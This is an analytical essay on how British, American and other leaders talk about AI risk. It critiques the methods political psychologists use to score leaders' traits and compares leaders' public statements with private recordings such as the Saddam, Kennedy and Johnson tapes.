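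A wish to please Trump may explain Britain's decisions on AI in February 2025, but it cannot explain why Starmer wanted his AI plan. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Within four weeks, Britain had sided with him in Paris and taken "safety" out of the institute's name, and the AI bill was falling behind schedule. However, Starmer had launched his plan a week before the inauguration, and Clifford had begun work on it while Biden was president.

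Burnham was also careful with Washington. He told MPs that AI lacked guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase". Trump had used the word in Shenzhen eleven days earlier, but Starmer had used it in June, and it is common in debates about AI. Burnham probably credited Trump to make his own principles easier for the Americans to accept before the G20 met in Miami.

Starmer also wanted to look different from Sunak. His government's press release announced a "marked move from the previous government's approach" (UK government, 2025), and in the speech he said he disagreed with the last government because it would "just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". This exaggerates the difference, since Sunak had promised a supercomputer and visas for foreign talent. Burnham praised Sunak for founding the institute. He had less reason to attack Starmer's Conservative predecessor than to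 distinguish himself from Starmer. Liz Kendall, Starmer's former technology secretary, wrote on the day of Burnham's warning that AI had not so far been a top priority for government (Kendall, *Prepare or decline*, 2026).

The desire to be different and the demand for growth explain Starmer's language in January 2025 better than his personality does. Burnham's change of tone is simpler to explain, because AI had improved enormously by November 2026 and his experts had just told him in writing that they were worried.

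### Money and staff

Starmer's government kept funding the institute that tests AI, which it might have cut if Starmer were more willing than Sunak to gamble on the technology. Its 2025 spending review gave £2 billion to the action plan for seizing AI's opportunities, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million of this was for the institute. Studying risks therefore received 12 per cent of the plan's money, a slightly larger share than in Sunak's speech, although the two sets of figures cover different projects and periods.

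The budget table of the technology department (DSIT) shows £66 million for the institute in one year and £60 million in each of the next four. If inflation were 2 per cent a year, the last £60 million would be worth about £57 million in the prices of the first of those four years. Sunak's speech gave no yearly breakdown of his initial £100 million, so these figures don't show whether the annual budget rose or fell when the government changed.

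The institute had about 30 technical researchers in the spring of 2024, shortly before Sunak lost the election. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech given less than three months after Starmer left, Burnham's AI minister put the number of technical experts at over a hundred (Narayan, 2026). Most of the growth therefore probably happened under Starmer, the prime minister who talked least about catastrophe.

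These figures count against the idea that Starmer's new words reflected a new willingness to run risks. They are not conclusive, because budgets change slowly and £60 million is a small sum for a government. As in the testing example, spending could also have stayed steady because two changes cancelled out, such as a higher estimate of the danger and a greater tolerance of it.

Burnham's government increased funding before he changed his language. On 23 October, more than a month before his warning, it promised the institute another £120 million and announced a £100 million laboratory for biological risks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the £120 million covers the same four years as the earlier £240 million, it raises the yearly budget from £60 million to £90 million. His office later gave a figure of £500 million, but that includes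 cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The October funding makes it less likely that the November warning was only a reaction to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

### What three prime ministers can show

Two handovers between three prime ministers are too few to measure how much each of five causes contributed, but they show that party cannot be the whole explanation. The tone changed again in 2026 while Labour stayed in power, and Burnham sounds more like the Conservative Sunak than like Starmer. Having Clifford as an adviser did not determine a prime minister's tone either.

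The comparison is not enough to rank the three men by their attitude to risk, because they saw different technology, held different beliefs about it, and all made nearly the same choice about binding rules. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found in November that Britain still had no legislative framework for the most advanced AI. The institute depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation, and the government has no power to stop a dangerous release.

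Burnham may soon have to decide how far to regulate AI companies, a choice that would separate him from his predecessors. In October his government proposed a new clause in a cyber security bill that would give it broad powers to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). Breese reported that month that ministers disagreed on how far to go (*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but on 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

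If Reynolds is right, using such powers would be a credible signal, because Britain would be sacrificing access to valuable technology for safety. Sunak and Starmer never had to show whether they would make that sacrifice. Burnham could still make it because he thinks the danger is great, so to judge his attitude to risk, an observer would also need to know how likely he thought harm was.

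## Scoring a leader's language for psychological traits

Calling Starmer upbeat and Burnham worried is a judgment about tone, and two readers may judge the same speech differently. Political psychologists try to avoid this problem by setting rules for which words are signs of which trait or belief, counting those words in a large amount of text, and comparing the totals with those of other leaders. The two main methods, Leadership Trait Analysis and operational code analysis, are forms of at-a-distance assessment, in which researchers estimate a leader's traits or beliefs from recorded words and acts without meeting the person. Operational code analysis produces a score for "risk orientation", but that score does not measure how willing a leader is to take risks.

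### Seven traits from interview answers

The political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed Leadership Trait Analysis over several decades. A researcher using this method first collects at least 50 of a leader's interview answers, each at least 100 words long. Hermann prefers interviews to speeches because leaders have less time to prepare and less help when they answer questions. The answers should come from different years, settings and subjects so that no single situation skews the result. The researcher, or more often now a computer program, then scores each answer for seven traits.

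| Trait | What the scorer looks for |
|---|---|
| Belief in one's ability to control events | Verbs in which the leader or the leader's group starts or plans an action |
| Need for power | Verbs in which the leader tries to influence, regulate or impress others |
| Conceptual complexity | Words such as "possibly" and "sometimes", against words such as "always" and "without a doubt" |
| Self-confidence | Uses of "I", "me" and "my" that present the speaker as in charge or admired |
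| Task focus | Words about getting work done, against words about people's feelings and cooperation |
| Distrust of others | Mentions of outsiders that express doubt or suspicion |
| In-group bias | Mentions of the leader's own group that praise it or stress its strength |

Each score is the share of opportunities in which the leader showed the trait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prime minister's answers contain 30 words of the "possibly" kind and 20 of the "always" kind. Her conceptual complexity is then 30/50, or 0.60. To interpret that score, the researcher compares it with those of a reference group. Hermann's includes more than 100 world leaders. If the group averages 0.45 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its members differ, is 0.10, the prime minister's score is 1.5 standard deviations above average. Researchers usually call a score high if it is more than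 one standard deviation above average.

None of the seven traits is an attitude to risk, so researchers have to infer it. *Presidential Risk Propensity and Intervention in Interstate Conflicts* uses presidents' "locus of control", meaning how far they believe they can control events, to measure their readiness to take risks by intervening in other countries' wars. This may predict interventions well, but believing that you can control events is largely a belief about the odds of success. A president who thinks he can control a war will expect the gamble to succeed, as Leader A did in the earlier example, and may not like risk at all.

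Optimism is ambiguous in the same way. *Military Aggression and Risk Predicted by Explanatory Style* scored how George H. W. Bush and Saddam Hussein explained events in the periods before military action or political conflict. More optimistic explanations tended to be followed by more aggressive and risky actions. The study covered only two leaders, so the result may not apply to others. Even if it does, it suggests that leaders take risks when they expect things to go well, which is a matter of risk perception.

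### Coding verbs for an operational code

An operational code is a set of beliefs about the nature of politics and the best means of acting in it. Nathan Leites, who studied the Soviet leadership for the American government, introduced the idea in the early 1950s. In 1969 the political scientist Alexander George reorganised it as ten questions. Five are about the world, including whether politics is essentially harmony or conflict. The other five are about how to act, including how a leader calculates, controls and accepts political risks.

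At first, scholars answered George's questions by reading whatever they could find and using their judgement. *Systematic Procedures for Operational Code Analysis* (Walker, Schafer and Young, 1998) replaced judgement with a system for coding verbs, which it tried out on Jimmy Carter. The coder notes whether each verb's subject is "self", meaning the leader or the leader's country, or "other", then places the verb on a six-step scale.

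| Value | Category | Example with "self" as the subject |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Punish | "We have cut off their supply of chips." |
| −2 | Threaten | "We will cut off their supply of chips." |
| −1 | Oppose or resist | "We reject their plan for controlling AI." |
| +1 | Appeal or support | "We call on them to join talks on AI safety." |
| +2 | Promise | "We will share our models with them." |
| +3 | Reward | "We have given them our safety tests." |

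The coder discards verbs that fit no category or are not aimed at a political target. The coders for *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World* (Walker, Schafer and Young, 1999) trained for about six hours and then agreed on roughly 90 per cent of verbs. Most researchers now use software, which applies the same rule every time, even when it does not suit the sentence.

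The coded verbs produce several indices. Suppose that 50 per cent of a leader's "self" verbs are appeals, 20 per cent promises, 10 per cent rewards, 10 per cent opposition, 5 per cent threats and 5 per cent punishments. The *direction of strategy* is the positive share minus the negative share:

0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

The *intensity of tactics* is the average value on the scale, divided by three so that it falls between −1 and +1:

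(0.50 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 − 0.10 × 1 − 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 3) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.28.

Both figures indicate a fairly cooperative leader. Applying the same subtraction to "other" verbs shows how friendly or hostile the leader thinks the political world is. *Control over historical development* is the number of "self" verbs divided by the total number of "self" and "other" verbs, so leaders score higher the more often they make themselves or their country the subject.

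Operational code researchers usually prefer speeches because they want to predict what a government will do. Walker and colleagues do not try to separate a president's own beliefs from the advice he takes, and they treat the result as the operational code of his administration. That is reasonable for predicting policy, but it means that a profile drawn from speeches is weak evidence about one person's character.

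The approach also assumes that leaders mostly act on the beliefs they express. *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*, a handbook edited by the psychiatrist Jerrold Post and first published in 2003, argues that they normally do but acknowledges that words and actions can differ for "short (and perhaps crucial) periods". Researchers have tested the assumption against private recordings.

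### The index called "risk orientation"

The risk score comes from how evenly a leader's "self" verbs are spread over the six categories. Write p for the share in each category. The researcher squares the six shares and adds them up. The sum is the chance that two verbs picked at random, with the first put back before the second pick, belong to the same category. For the leader above it is

0.50² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.315.

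The index of variation is

(6/5) × (1 − 0.315) = 0.822,

where the factor 6/5 makes the index equal 1 when all six shares are the same. Risk orientation is one minus the variation:

1 − 0.822 = 0.178.

This scale is easy to read backwards. It runs from 0.0, "risk averse", for a leader who uses many tactics, to 1.0, "risk acceptant", for one who keeps to a few. The table of indices in Walker and colleagues' 1999 article and Post's handbook both give this direction. *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders* (Dyson and Parent, 2017) has a later version of the table that misprints the low end, so that 1.0 means both risk-acceptant and risk-averse.

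Walker and colleagues linked repetition to risk because a leader who offers only promises and rewards could be exploited by a rival who takes them and gives nothing back. Mixing in some threats limits the damage. On this reasoning, a leader who varies tactics is hedging, much as an investor does by spreading money over several companies.

The index is still a poor measure of risk attitude, because it does not depend on which tactics the leader uses. If the leader above swapped appeals and punishments, so that half the verbs were punishments and 5 per cent were appeals, the score would still be 0.178. A leader who only expressed support would score 1, the same as one who only punished. The problem appears in Dyson and Parent's own example of the coding, a sentence of Putin's: "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." Its only coded verb is a punishment, so it gets the maximum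 score and the label "risk acceptant".

The handbook's example scores a December 1961 speech by Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, at 0.03. (The shares it prints for him give about 0.06, which is also very low.) The text describes this score as a "risk-averse orientation", while the table beside it describes it as "very low predictability". The second description is more accurate, because a careful diplomat might use a wide range of tactics, as Rusk did, but so could a reckless leader who wanted to keep opponents guessing.

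The formula also contains no odds or values for outcomes. Leaders A, B and C, who raced for different reasons, could have used the same mixture of promises and threats.

### A million words of Putin

Dyson and Parent collected 1,057,709 words that Putin had said about 13 foreign-policy topics in speeches and interviews, from his first day as acting president to the end of 2016. They compared him with 11 leaders of major powers and five leaders of what they call rogue states. *In His Own Words* (Dyson and Parent, 2017), a shorter account for general readers, lists Xi Jinping, Barack Obama and Angela Merkel among the major-power leaders, and Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad among the leaders of rogue states.

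| Index | Putin | Major-power leaders | Rogue-state leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness of the political world (−1 to +1) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Direction of own strategy (−1 to +1) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Control over historical development (0 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Risk orientation (0 to 1) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

On most subjects, Putin talked like an ordinary leader of a large country, but he spoke about terrorism with extraordinary hostility. Dyson and Parent also conclude that he is preoccupied with control, which they connect to his time as a KGB officer in Dresden, where he watched East German state power collapse in 1989. His biography makes this plausible, but the index only shows that he made himself or Russia the subject unusually often. That could also happen if interviewers kept asking him about Russia's actions.

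They use changes in Putin's language over time to assess whether he is a strategist or an opportunist. When he spoke about the United States, the European Union and NATO, his score for seeing the political world as friendly averaged 0.54 before 2014 and 0.22 from 2014 to 2016. His language about NATO became hostile only after he intervened in Ukraine. They take this as evidence that he seized an opportunity and justified it later. But if Putin had planned the intervention, he might have hidden his hostility until he acted.

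Putin's risk orientation score is well above the major-power average, and the difference is statistically significant. But he was rated "risk acceptant" mainly because 57 per cent of his coded "self" verbs were appeals or expressions of support, the mildest form of cooperation.

Part of the gap may also come from averaging. Dyson and Parent averaged Putin's scores over 168 files, which they had divided by topic and year. If one file contained only punishments and another only rewards, each would score 1 and their average would be 1, but a single file containing both would score 0.4. Applying the formula to the average shares that Dyson and Parent report gives about 0.25 for Putin and 0.20 for the major-power leaders, which reduces the gap from 0.15 to 0.05. Putin may have been repetitive within each topic but fairly ordinary overall.

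The profile's evidence also has gaps. Dyson and Parent treat the Kremlin's website as a complete and verbatim record, but its English transcript of the 2017 lesson in Yaroslavl is incomplete. They acknowledge that their collection "almost certainly includes some disingenuous speech" and excludes private deliberations. The collection ends eight months before the Yaroslavl lesson, so it can provide a baseline for how Putin talked about foreign policy but can't be used to assess what he said about AI.

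### Does personality predict risk-taking?

Even a perfect personality score would help only if personality predicts which gambles people accept. Kowert and Hermann (1997), in *Who Takes Risks?*, tested this on 126 people. Each person answered three questionnaires about willingness to take risks and took two personality tests, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator and the revised NEO inventory, which measures the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness.

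Kowert and Hermann asked why prospect theory, which ties risk-taking to losses, had consistently failed to predict how a third or more of the people in experiments behaved. This is a serious gap in studying leaders, because any one president may belong to that minority. They found strong links between personality and general risk-taking. Contrary to the theory, some people were especially willing to take risks for gains, and others were especially unlikely to take them when facing losses.

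They suggested that personality might affect the point from which people measure gains and losses. A thrill-seeker may set such high goals that he feels he is losing while others think he is doing well. If so, a president who seems to gamble from a position of strength may think his country is already falling short. His personality would then affect how he sees the stakes as well as his attitude to risk.

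Two later works make it harder to apply such findings to leaders and AI. The Risk and Decision Making Lab's *Meta-Analysis on Risk Taking Published in JRP* (2022) summarises a review of 133 samples, which found that willingness to take risks is distinct from the Big Five and helps to predict behaviour that they do not. A profile of a leader's extraversion or agreeableness would therefore not fully capture their attitude to risk. *Personality and Risk Taking* points out that risk attitude, as expected utility theory defines it, varies greatly with the kind of decision and how it is presented, so a leader who takes risks in war may be careful with technology, or the reverse.

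Circumstances can also outweigh personality. Experts who filled in personality questionnaires about American presidents rated John F. Kennedy highest for excitement-seeking. Yet in the Berlin crisis of 1961 he built up American forces while offering to negotiate, and rejected a riskier plan to declare a national emergency and refuse to talk. He had to consider the danger of nuclear war and his failure at the Bay of Pigs a few months earlier.

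### Language models as coders

Older programs look for words on a list. A large language model can consider the whole sentence, so it should be better at recognising a trait that a speaker expresses indirectly. *Measuring Politicians' Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis* (Birkenmaier and Lechner, 2025) tested this on 46 leading German politicians, using interviews, Facebook posts and parliamentary speeches from 2017 to 2024. The two traits it looked for were *agency* (assertiveness and the will to take control) and *communion* (empathy and compassion).

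Three people labelled 1,000 sentences by hand. Their agreement on the two traits was between 0.70 and 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is acceptable but not high. Several models then labelled sentences that already had human labels. The best, DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.77 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed signs of a trait and false alarms. GPT-4o scored 0.76. An older type of program that only counts words scored no higher than 0.63.

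Birkenmaier and Lechner also checked whether the results made political sense. DeepSeek-V3 detected signs of communion in 19 per cent of sentences by politicians from Germany's Left party, but in about 6 per cent of those from the right-wing AfD and the liberal FDP. This fits earlier research on empathy and ideology, although a model that misclassified left-wing policies as compassion would produce a similar pattern.

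In their test on the September 2024 debate between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, which speaker scores higher on agency depends on which sentences are counted. Of the sentences in which DeepSeek-V3 found either trait, 63 per cent of Trump's expressed agency, against 41 per cent of Harris's. The researchers read this as confirming that Trump signals more agency. But the model found a trait in only about 10 per cent of all Trump's sentences and about 23 per cent of Harris's, so agency appeared in roughly 6 per cent of all his sentences and 9 per cent of hers.

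Both models date from 2024, and current ones can probably match human coders more closely, but that would not make the scores a better measure of a politician's inner character. Birkenmaier and Lechner explain that every public remark mixes personality with deliberate self-presentation, in proportions that nobody can determine from the text. This is not a problem for their own study, which set out to measure the public persona, the impression that voters receive, but it is the main difficulty for someone who wants to know which risks a president would accept in private.

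### Scoring statements about AI

The profiles described so far draw on what politicians said about foreign policy or politics in general, not about AI. The first problem with applying these methods to statements on AI is the small amount of text. Hermann's minimum comes to 5,000 words of interview answers, and Walker and colleagues used only speeches of at least 1,500 words. The English version of Xi's 2025 study-session speech is a summary of about 540 words written by someone else. In Yaroslavl, Putin said only a few sentences about AI.

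Short texts also raise the risk score. The leader in the worked example scores 0.178 over a very large number of verbs. A text with 12 of that leader's coded verbs would score about 0.25 on average, and one with six about 0.32. A president who posts briefly about AI would therefore look more "risk acceptant" than one with the same habits who gives long speeches about it.

An operational code may leave out the most famous sentences, which are also the ones people most want to interpret. Coders score only statements in which one political actor acts towards another. Neither "Whoever wins AI wins" nor Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world describes such an act, so a coder who followed the rules would probably discard both.

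Stock phrases cause the opposite problem, because a program counts them every time. Xi's "always under human control" contains "always", which lowers a speaker's score for conceptual complexity. If he says it in ten speeches, he looks more rigid, even if a party office wrote the phrase once and nobody has reconsidered it since. Repetition also affects the risk index. A speech with 12 coded verbs, two in each category, scores 0. If a speechwriter repeats one of the promises six more times, the score rises to 0.11.

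Translators can change a score by choosing a different word. A program might read the English phrase "laying great emphasis" in Xi's Shanghai speech as strong support for safety, but read the Chinese wording as a balance between safety and development. Software built for English should not score a translation unless a speaker of the original language has checked the passages that matter most.

Words about threat and control are the hardest to score, because they are part of the vocabulary of AI policy. If a prime minister promises to test, monitor and restrict AI models, a program could count those verbs as signs of a need for power, although the promise may come from fear of an accident. In September 2026 Trump denied the threat from AI by mocking people who say that "AI is going to kill us". A program that did not detect the mockery could record an extremely hostile act by an "other" and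 score him as feeling threatened.

The coder also has to decide whether AI is an "other" at all. Suppose a leader's speeches contain 40 verbs about other countries, 28 of them cooperative and 12 hostile. The friendliness score is 0.40, which Post's handbook would round to "definitely friendly". If the leader also describes ten harmful things that AI might do, and the coder counts them, the score falls to

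(28 − 22) ÷ 50 = 0.12,

which counts as "mixed". The leader's opinion of other countries has not changed.

A researcher could reduce these problems by scoring AI passages separately from the leader's other remarks, counting each stock phrase once and checking a sample by hand. Designing categories specifically for attitude to risk would be better still. A language model could label each sentence as a claim about odds, a claim about stakes, or a statement about how much danger the speaker would accept for a given benefit. Trump's "won't happen" is a claim about odds, and Putin's sentence about ruling the world is a claim about stakes. Starmer's wish for a government "emboldened to take risks" comes close to the third category, though he was talking about public services. Human coders would have to agree on such labels before anyone could trust a model's. Most leaders would probably have almost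 no statements in the third category.

### The rule against remote diagnosis

Psychiatrists in the United States face a further restriction. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 of them whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. About 2,400 replied, and nearly half of those said he was not. Some of these also offered diagnoses, though they had never met him. Goldwater sued the magazine and won.

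Under the Goldwater rule, which the American Psychiatric Association adopted in 1973, it is unethical for a psychiatrist to offer a professional opinion about a public figure without having examined the person and obtained proper authorisation. In 2017 the association confirmed that the rule covers professional opinions about a person's behaviour or speech even when the psychiatrist names no illness. Critics within the profession object that the rule silences the people best able to warn the public about a dangerous leader. Its defenders answer that a diagnosis from television is unreliable and can harm both the person and public trust in psychiatry.

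The rule applies only to the association's members, so it doesn't cover political scientists who study leaders by counting verbs. It also lets psychiatrists explain in general terms what a condition is or how people respond to danger. The association has accepted scholarly profiles of historical figures as long as they contain no clinical diagnosis and meet academic standards, including peer review.

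Scoring a trait is also different from diagnosing an illness. A high score for distrust in Hermann's system means that a leader voices more suspicion of outsiders than other leaders do. It does not measure paranoia. Dyson and Parent say their kind of analysis cannot judge Putin's sanity, so they ask which group of leaders he resembles. An observer of AI policy can likewise report that Trump plays down the danger more than Burnham does, without attributing the difference to a disorder.

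## Testing public words against private records

Trait scores and comparisons of speeches both rely mainly on leaders' public statements. If politicians say something different in private, counting the verbs in those statements shows only how they present themselves in public. A few leaders left recordings of their private conversations, and researchers have compared these with their speeches. They found that public words are a fair guide to whom a leader regards as an enemy, but a much poorer guide to how the leader judges an uncertain outcome.

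### Saddam Hussein's tapes

Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi dictator, recorded thousands of his own meetings and telephone calls so that he could check what his ministers had promised him. In January 1981, after a series of frustrating calls with his generals, he ordered his staff to record every call. The American government captured the recordings when his regime collapsed in 2003, as Woods, Palkki and Stout explain in *The Saddam Tapes*, a volume of translated transcripts. Saddam is a main speaker on about 2,300 tapes, though very few date from his last two years in power.

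In 2014 Alexandra Raleigh and Stephen Dyson, who later co-wrote the profile of Putin, compared 58,000 of Saddam's private words with 330,000 words from his speeches and interviews between 1977 and 2000. They used the software that scores traits and operational codes to rate both sets on four measures: how friendly he made other countries sound, how cooperative he made his own side sound, how far he believed he could control events, and his conceptual complexity. They scored all his remarks on world politics together, then those on the United States, Iran and Israel separately, which gave 16 comparisons between public and private speech.

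In 13 of the 16, Saddam was on the same side of the average for 110 world leaders in private as in public. Dyson and Raleigh also count 13 in which his two scores were within one standard deviation of each other. They conclude that he was largely the same political actor among colleagues as in front of a crowd. The main difference was that he used more complex language in private, with more words like "possibility" and fewer like "absolutely".

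The agreement comes mostly from Saddam's hostility. All eight comparisons on the first two measures match, but he was usually so much more hostile than other leaders that he could have softened his language considerably and still scored as more hostile than average. On control and complexity, only five of eight match, compared with an average of four by chance, and one of the five counts only because his private score on Iran was exactly average. Yet of the four measures, these two are closest to a leader's beliefs about uncertain outcomes.

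His remarks about the United States differed most. The table shows how many standard deviations he was above or below the average leader.

| Measure | All topics, public | All topics, private | United States, public | United States, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness of others | −1.05 | −1.21 | −2.11 | −0.79 |
| Cooperativeness of own side | −1.27 | −1.87 | −1.13 | −4.53 |
| Belief in control | +0.50 | +1.25 | +0.75 | +1.25 |
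| Conceptual complexity | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.50 | +1.50 |

In public, Saddam made the Americans sound more hostile than he did in private, and he made Iraq's own conduct sound far milder. Dyson and Raleigh call these differences of degree, because he was hostile in both settings. But the gap on Iraq's conduct is 3.4 standard deviations, and an American official who relied on the speeches would have badly underestimated how aggressively he talked about Iraq's actions in private. The private sample on the United States is only about 7,000 words, so the gap's exact size is uncertain. The printed scores also show a fourth gap of more than one standard deviation, in his sense of control over Iran. That would leave 12 comparisons within one standard deviation instead of 13, though rounding may explain the discrepancy.

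If other leaders also speak more tentatively in private, their public statements about AI are better evidence of what they think than of how sure they are. Trump's "won't happen" would then be good evidence that he thinks catastrophe unlikely, but not that he has no doubts. Claims to be in control also need careful reading, because Saddam claimed more influence over Israel in public than he did among his advisers, although on most subjects he sounded more in control in private.

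### Kennedy before and during the missile crisis

John F. Kennedy secretly recorded many of his White House meetings, and two studies have compared his public and private operational codes. In a 2009 study, Jonathan Renshon compared official speeches from the summer of 1962 with transcripts of private discussions from the same months. He found the two codes "remarkably similar", according to Kostoulas's 2019 student thesis at Leiden University, *The Public and Private Beliefs of Margaret Thatcher*.

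*The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Marfleet, 2000) covers a much more dangerous period a few months later, after American spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Marfleet applied the same verb-coding system to public statements and newly available records to find out how the crisis affected Kennedy's beliefs. He found evidence that Kennedy was belligerent in private at first. Kostoulas counts Marfleet among the researchers who saw no sign of *impression management* (choosing words to create a desired impression), but this is hard to reconcile with Marfleet's own summary.

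The two findings about Kennedy can both be right. Renshon studied an ordinary summer, when a president has less reason to hide a sudden change of mind, while Marfleet studied an emergency. On 16 October 1962, the first day of discussions, Kennedy expected to bomb the missile sites. He gave no hint of this in his public speeches that week. When he told the country about the missiles on 22 October, he announced a naval blockade instead.

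An observer with only the summer speeches could therefore have understood Kennedy's general beliefs well without knowing what he would do in October. A recording of the first meeting would have misled the observer too, because Kennedy changed his mind within days. Neither study isolates his attitude to risk. A president who favours an air strike may accept a high chance of nuclear war, or he may think the other side will not retaliate.

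### A weaker test on Thatcher and Reagan

In a small test, Kostoulas compared nine public speeches with six texts that she classed as private for each of two leaders, Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan. Of 16 operational code indices, one differed significantly between public and private texts for Thatcher, and seven did for Reagan. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 16 tests would produce almost one false positive on average, so the single difference for Thatcher may be due to chance.

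The "risk orientation" index measures how much a speaker repeats one kind of tactic, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a greater willingness to gamble. Reagan's score rose from 0.25 in public to 0.53 in private, while the share of his coded verbs that were appeals or expressions of support rose from 48 to 74 per cent, as one would expect in polite letters to other leaders. Some of the private texts were also short, which raises the score slightly. In a text with 20 coded verbs, a true score of 0.25 would come out at about 0.29.

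For each leader, two of the six "private" texts were press or television interviews, and officials usually draft the letters that heads of government send one another. Reagan's results may therefore reflect the difference between a speech and a diplomatic letter more than the difference between what he said and what he thought.

### What Johnson said on the telephone

*The Political Universe of Lyndon B. Johnson and His Advisors* (Walker and Schafer, 2000) compares President Johnson's public statements on Vietnam with his advisers' private memoranda. The comparison can show whether Johnson sounded like his advisers, but not whether he meant what he said. His recorded telephone calls are more useful for judging his sincerity, even without any scoring.

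On 27 May 1964 Johnson told his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that the conflict in Vietnam looked like another Korea. He did not think it was worth fighting for, but he did not think the United States could get out either, according to *Lyndon Johnson and McGeorge Bundy on 27 May 1964*, a transcript edited by McKee, High and Dunn. He expected China to join in, doubted that American troops could get anywhere fighting 10,000 miles from home, and asked, "What the hell is Vietnam worth to me?" In public he said that the United States had vital interests to defend there. The Los Angeles Times' *LBJ's Viet Words Return to Haunt Him* presents his private and public statements together as proof that he lied to the nation.

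In the call, Johnson discussed both the odds and the stakes, which most public statements about AI don't do. He thought the odds of success were poor and the prize was small, but he also thought retreat was dangerous, since the Communists might "just chase you right into your own kitchen". The next year he sent large numbers of ground troops. Someone with those beliefs resembles Leader C in the earlier example, who takes a bad gamble because holding back seems worse.

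A program that scored Johnson's hostility to communism would probably have rated him consistent in public and private, but it would have missed how much gloomier he was about the war in private. Voters who heard only his speeches might have thought he was confident. Consistency about an enemy is therefore weak evidence of consistency about risk.

Bundy also told Johnson that he could "make the threat without having made your own internal decision" to carry it out, as Bundy thought Kennedy had done at least once. A president who follows that advice has made no private decision for his public threat to reveal or contradict. Leaders who promise to win the AI race, or to "rein in" AI companies if necessary, may also not have decided whether to follow through.

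### Private talk is also a performance

Minutes before he spoke to Bundy, Johnson telephoned Senator Richard Russell, an old friend who strongly opposed sending more troops. Johnson said of the decision to send them, "I just haven't got the nerve to do it." The historian Robert Dallek warns, according to American RadioWorks, that Johnson sometimes exaggerated his agreement with people to win their confidence or to test ideas. Johnson knew Russell's opinion, so he had a reason to sound doubtful whether or not he was.

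Johnson's call to Bundy makes his doubts more credible. A week earlier, Bundy had told him that the war needed more American special forces on the ground, so Johnson had less to gain by feigning reluctance with him. Yet Johnson expressed the same doubts to him, and told both men the same story about a sergeant on his staff with six children. He may still have been trying out an argument. *A Confirmed Cold Warrior?*, a paper on the telephone tapes, concludes that Johnson was on balance a reluctant interventionist, but grants that the evidence in the recordings is mixed.

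Saddam's private audience is a greater problem, because his ministers had good reason to fear him and he had good reason to look strong in front of them. Dyson and Raleigh accept that he may have been performing in private as well as in public, and that only something as intimate as a diary could rule this out.

Meeting records can also mislead because advisers do much of the talking. "We need a way to get out of Vietnam," Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Kennedy in October 1963, while the administration was publicly committed to the war. Selverstone, in *The Kennedy Vietnam Tapes*, calls this a remarkable plea for the time. On its own, the remark is not evidence of what Kennedy believed.

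### Leaders are still learning about AI

Saddam, Kennedy and Johnson were talking about war and foreign enemies, which they had thought about for most of their careers. Their opinions had time to settle, so unsurprisingly their public and private remarks often matched. AI is newer to politicians. Biden saw a demonstration of ChatGPT only about six months before he signed his order on AI.

When Trump presented his AI Action Plan in July 2025, he said he had once wanted to break up Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, although he had not heard of the company before. He said his advisers told him that competitors would need years to catch up. The story flattered Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was in the audience, so Trump may have embellished the details. But politicians seldom invent stories in which they know less than their staff, so this one is fairly good evidence that Trump's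 opinions about the AI industry were recent.

A leader whose views on AI are still forming can sincerely tell one visitor in private that it is frightening and tell another, a month later, that the fear is exaggerated. An observer who finds only one of these remarks may mistake a passing opinion for a settled one, so the date matters more for a private remark about AI than for one about an old enemy.

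### What has emerged about private conversations on AI

Governments treat private messages as valuable evidence. Katagiri and Min found that private messages changed the White House's assessments during the Berlin crisis more than public statements did. But when a private remark on AI becomes public, it is usually because somebody chose to reveal it, and that person's motives affect how far to trust the account.

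Recordings of speakers who have forgotten the microphone avoid this problem. At a White House dinner for technology executives on 4 September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States by 2028. A live microphone later picked him up apologising to Trump and saying he had not been sure which number Trump wanted. The recording is highly reliable evidence of what he said. His words suggest that he may have chosen a public estimate of AI investment to please the president, but they don't show how much danger either man would accept.

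Leaders' own accounts of private talks are less reliable. On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that he had spoken to AI executives about making the American public "rich", perhaps by having the government take a stake in their companies. The Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026) cites four unnamed people who said his remarks surprised some of the leading firms. Trump may have talked to other firms, or treated a brief exchange as a negotiation. The companies also had a reason to distance themselves from the idea. Four sources are better than one, but if all four worked for the same few companies, they may have been repeating one account. The report is moderately good evidence that no broad agreement existed, but very weak evidence of what Trump said in any conversation.

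The testing order that Trump refused to sign in May 2026 is more relevant to risk. PBS's *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026) reports the public reason he gave that day. He also told an interviewer the next morning that he had "many" concerns. *Trump had 'many' concerns about AI draft policy order*, by Burns, Miller and Haslett, describes White House officials and industry representatives trying to sort out the confusion.

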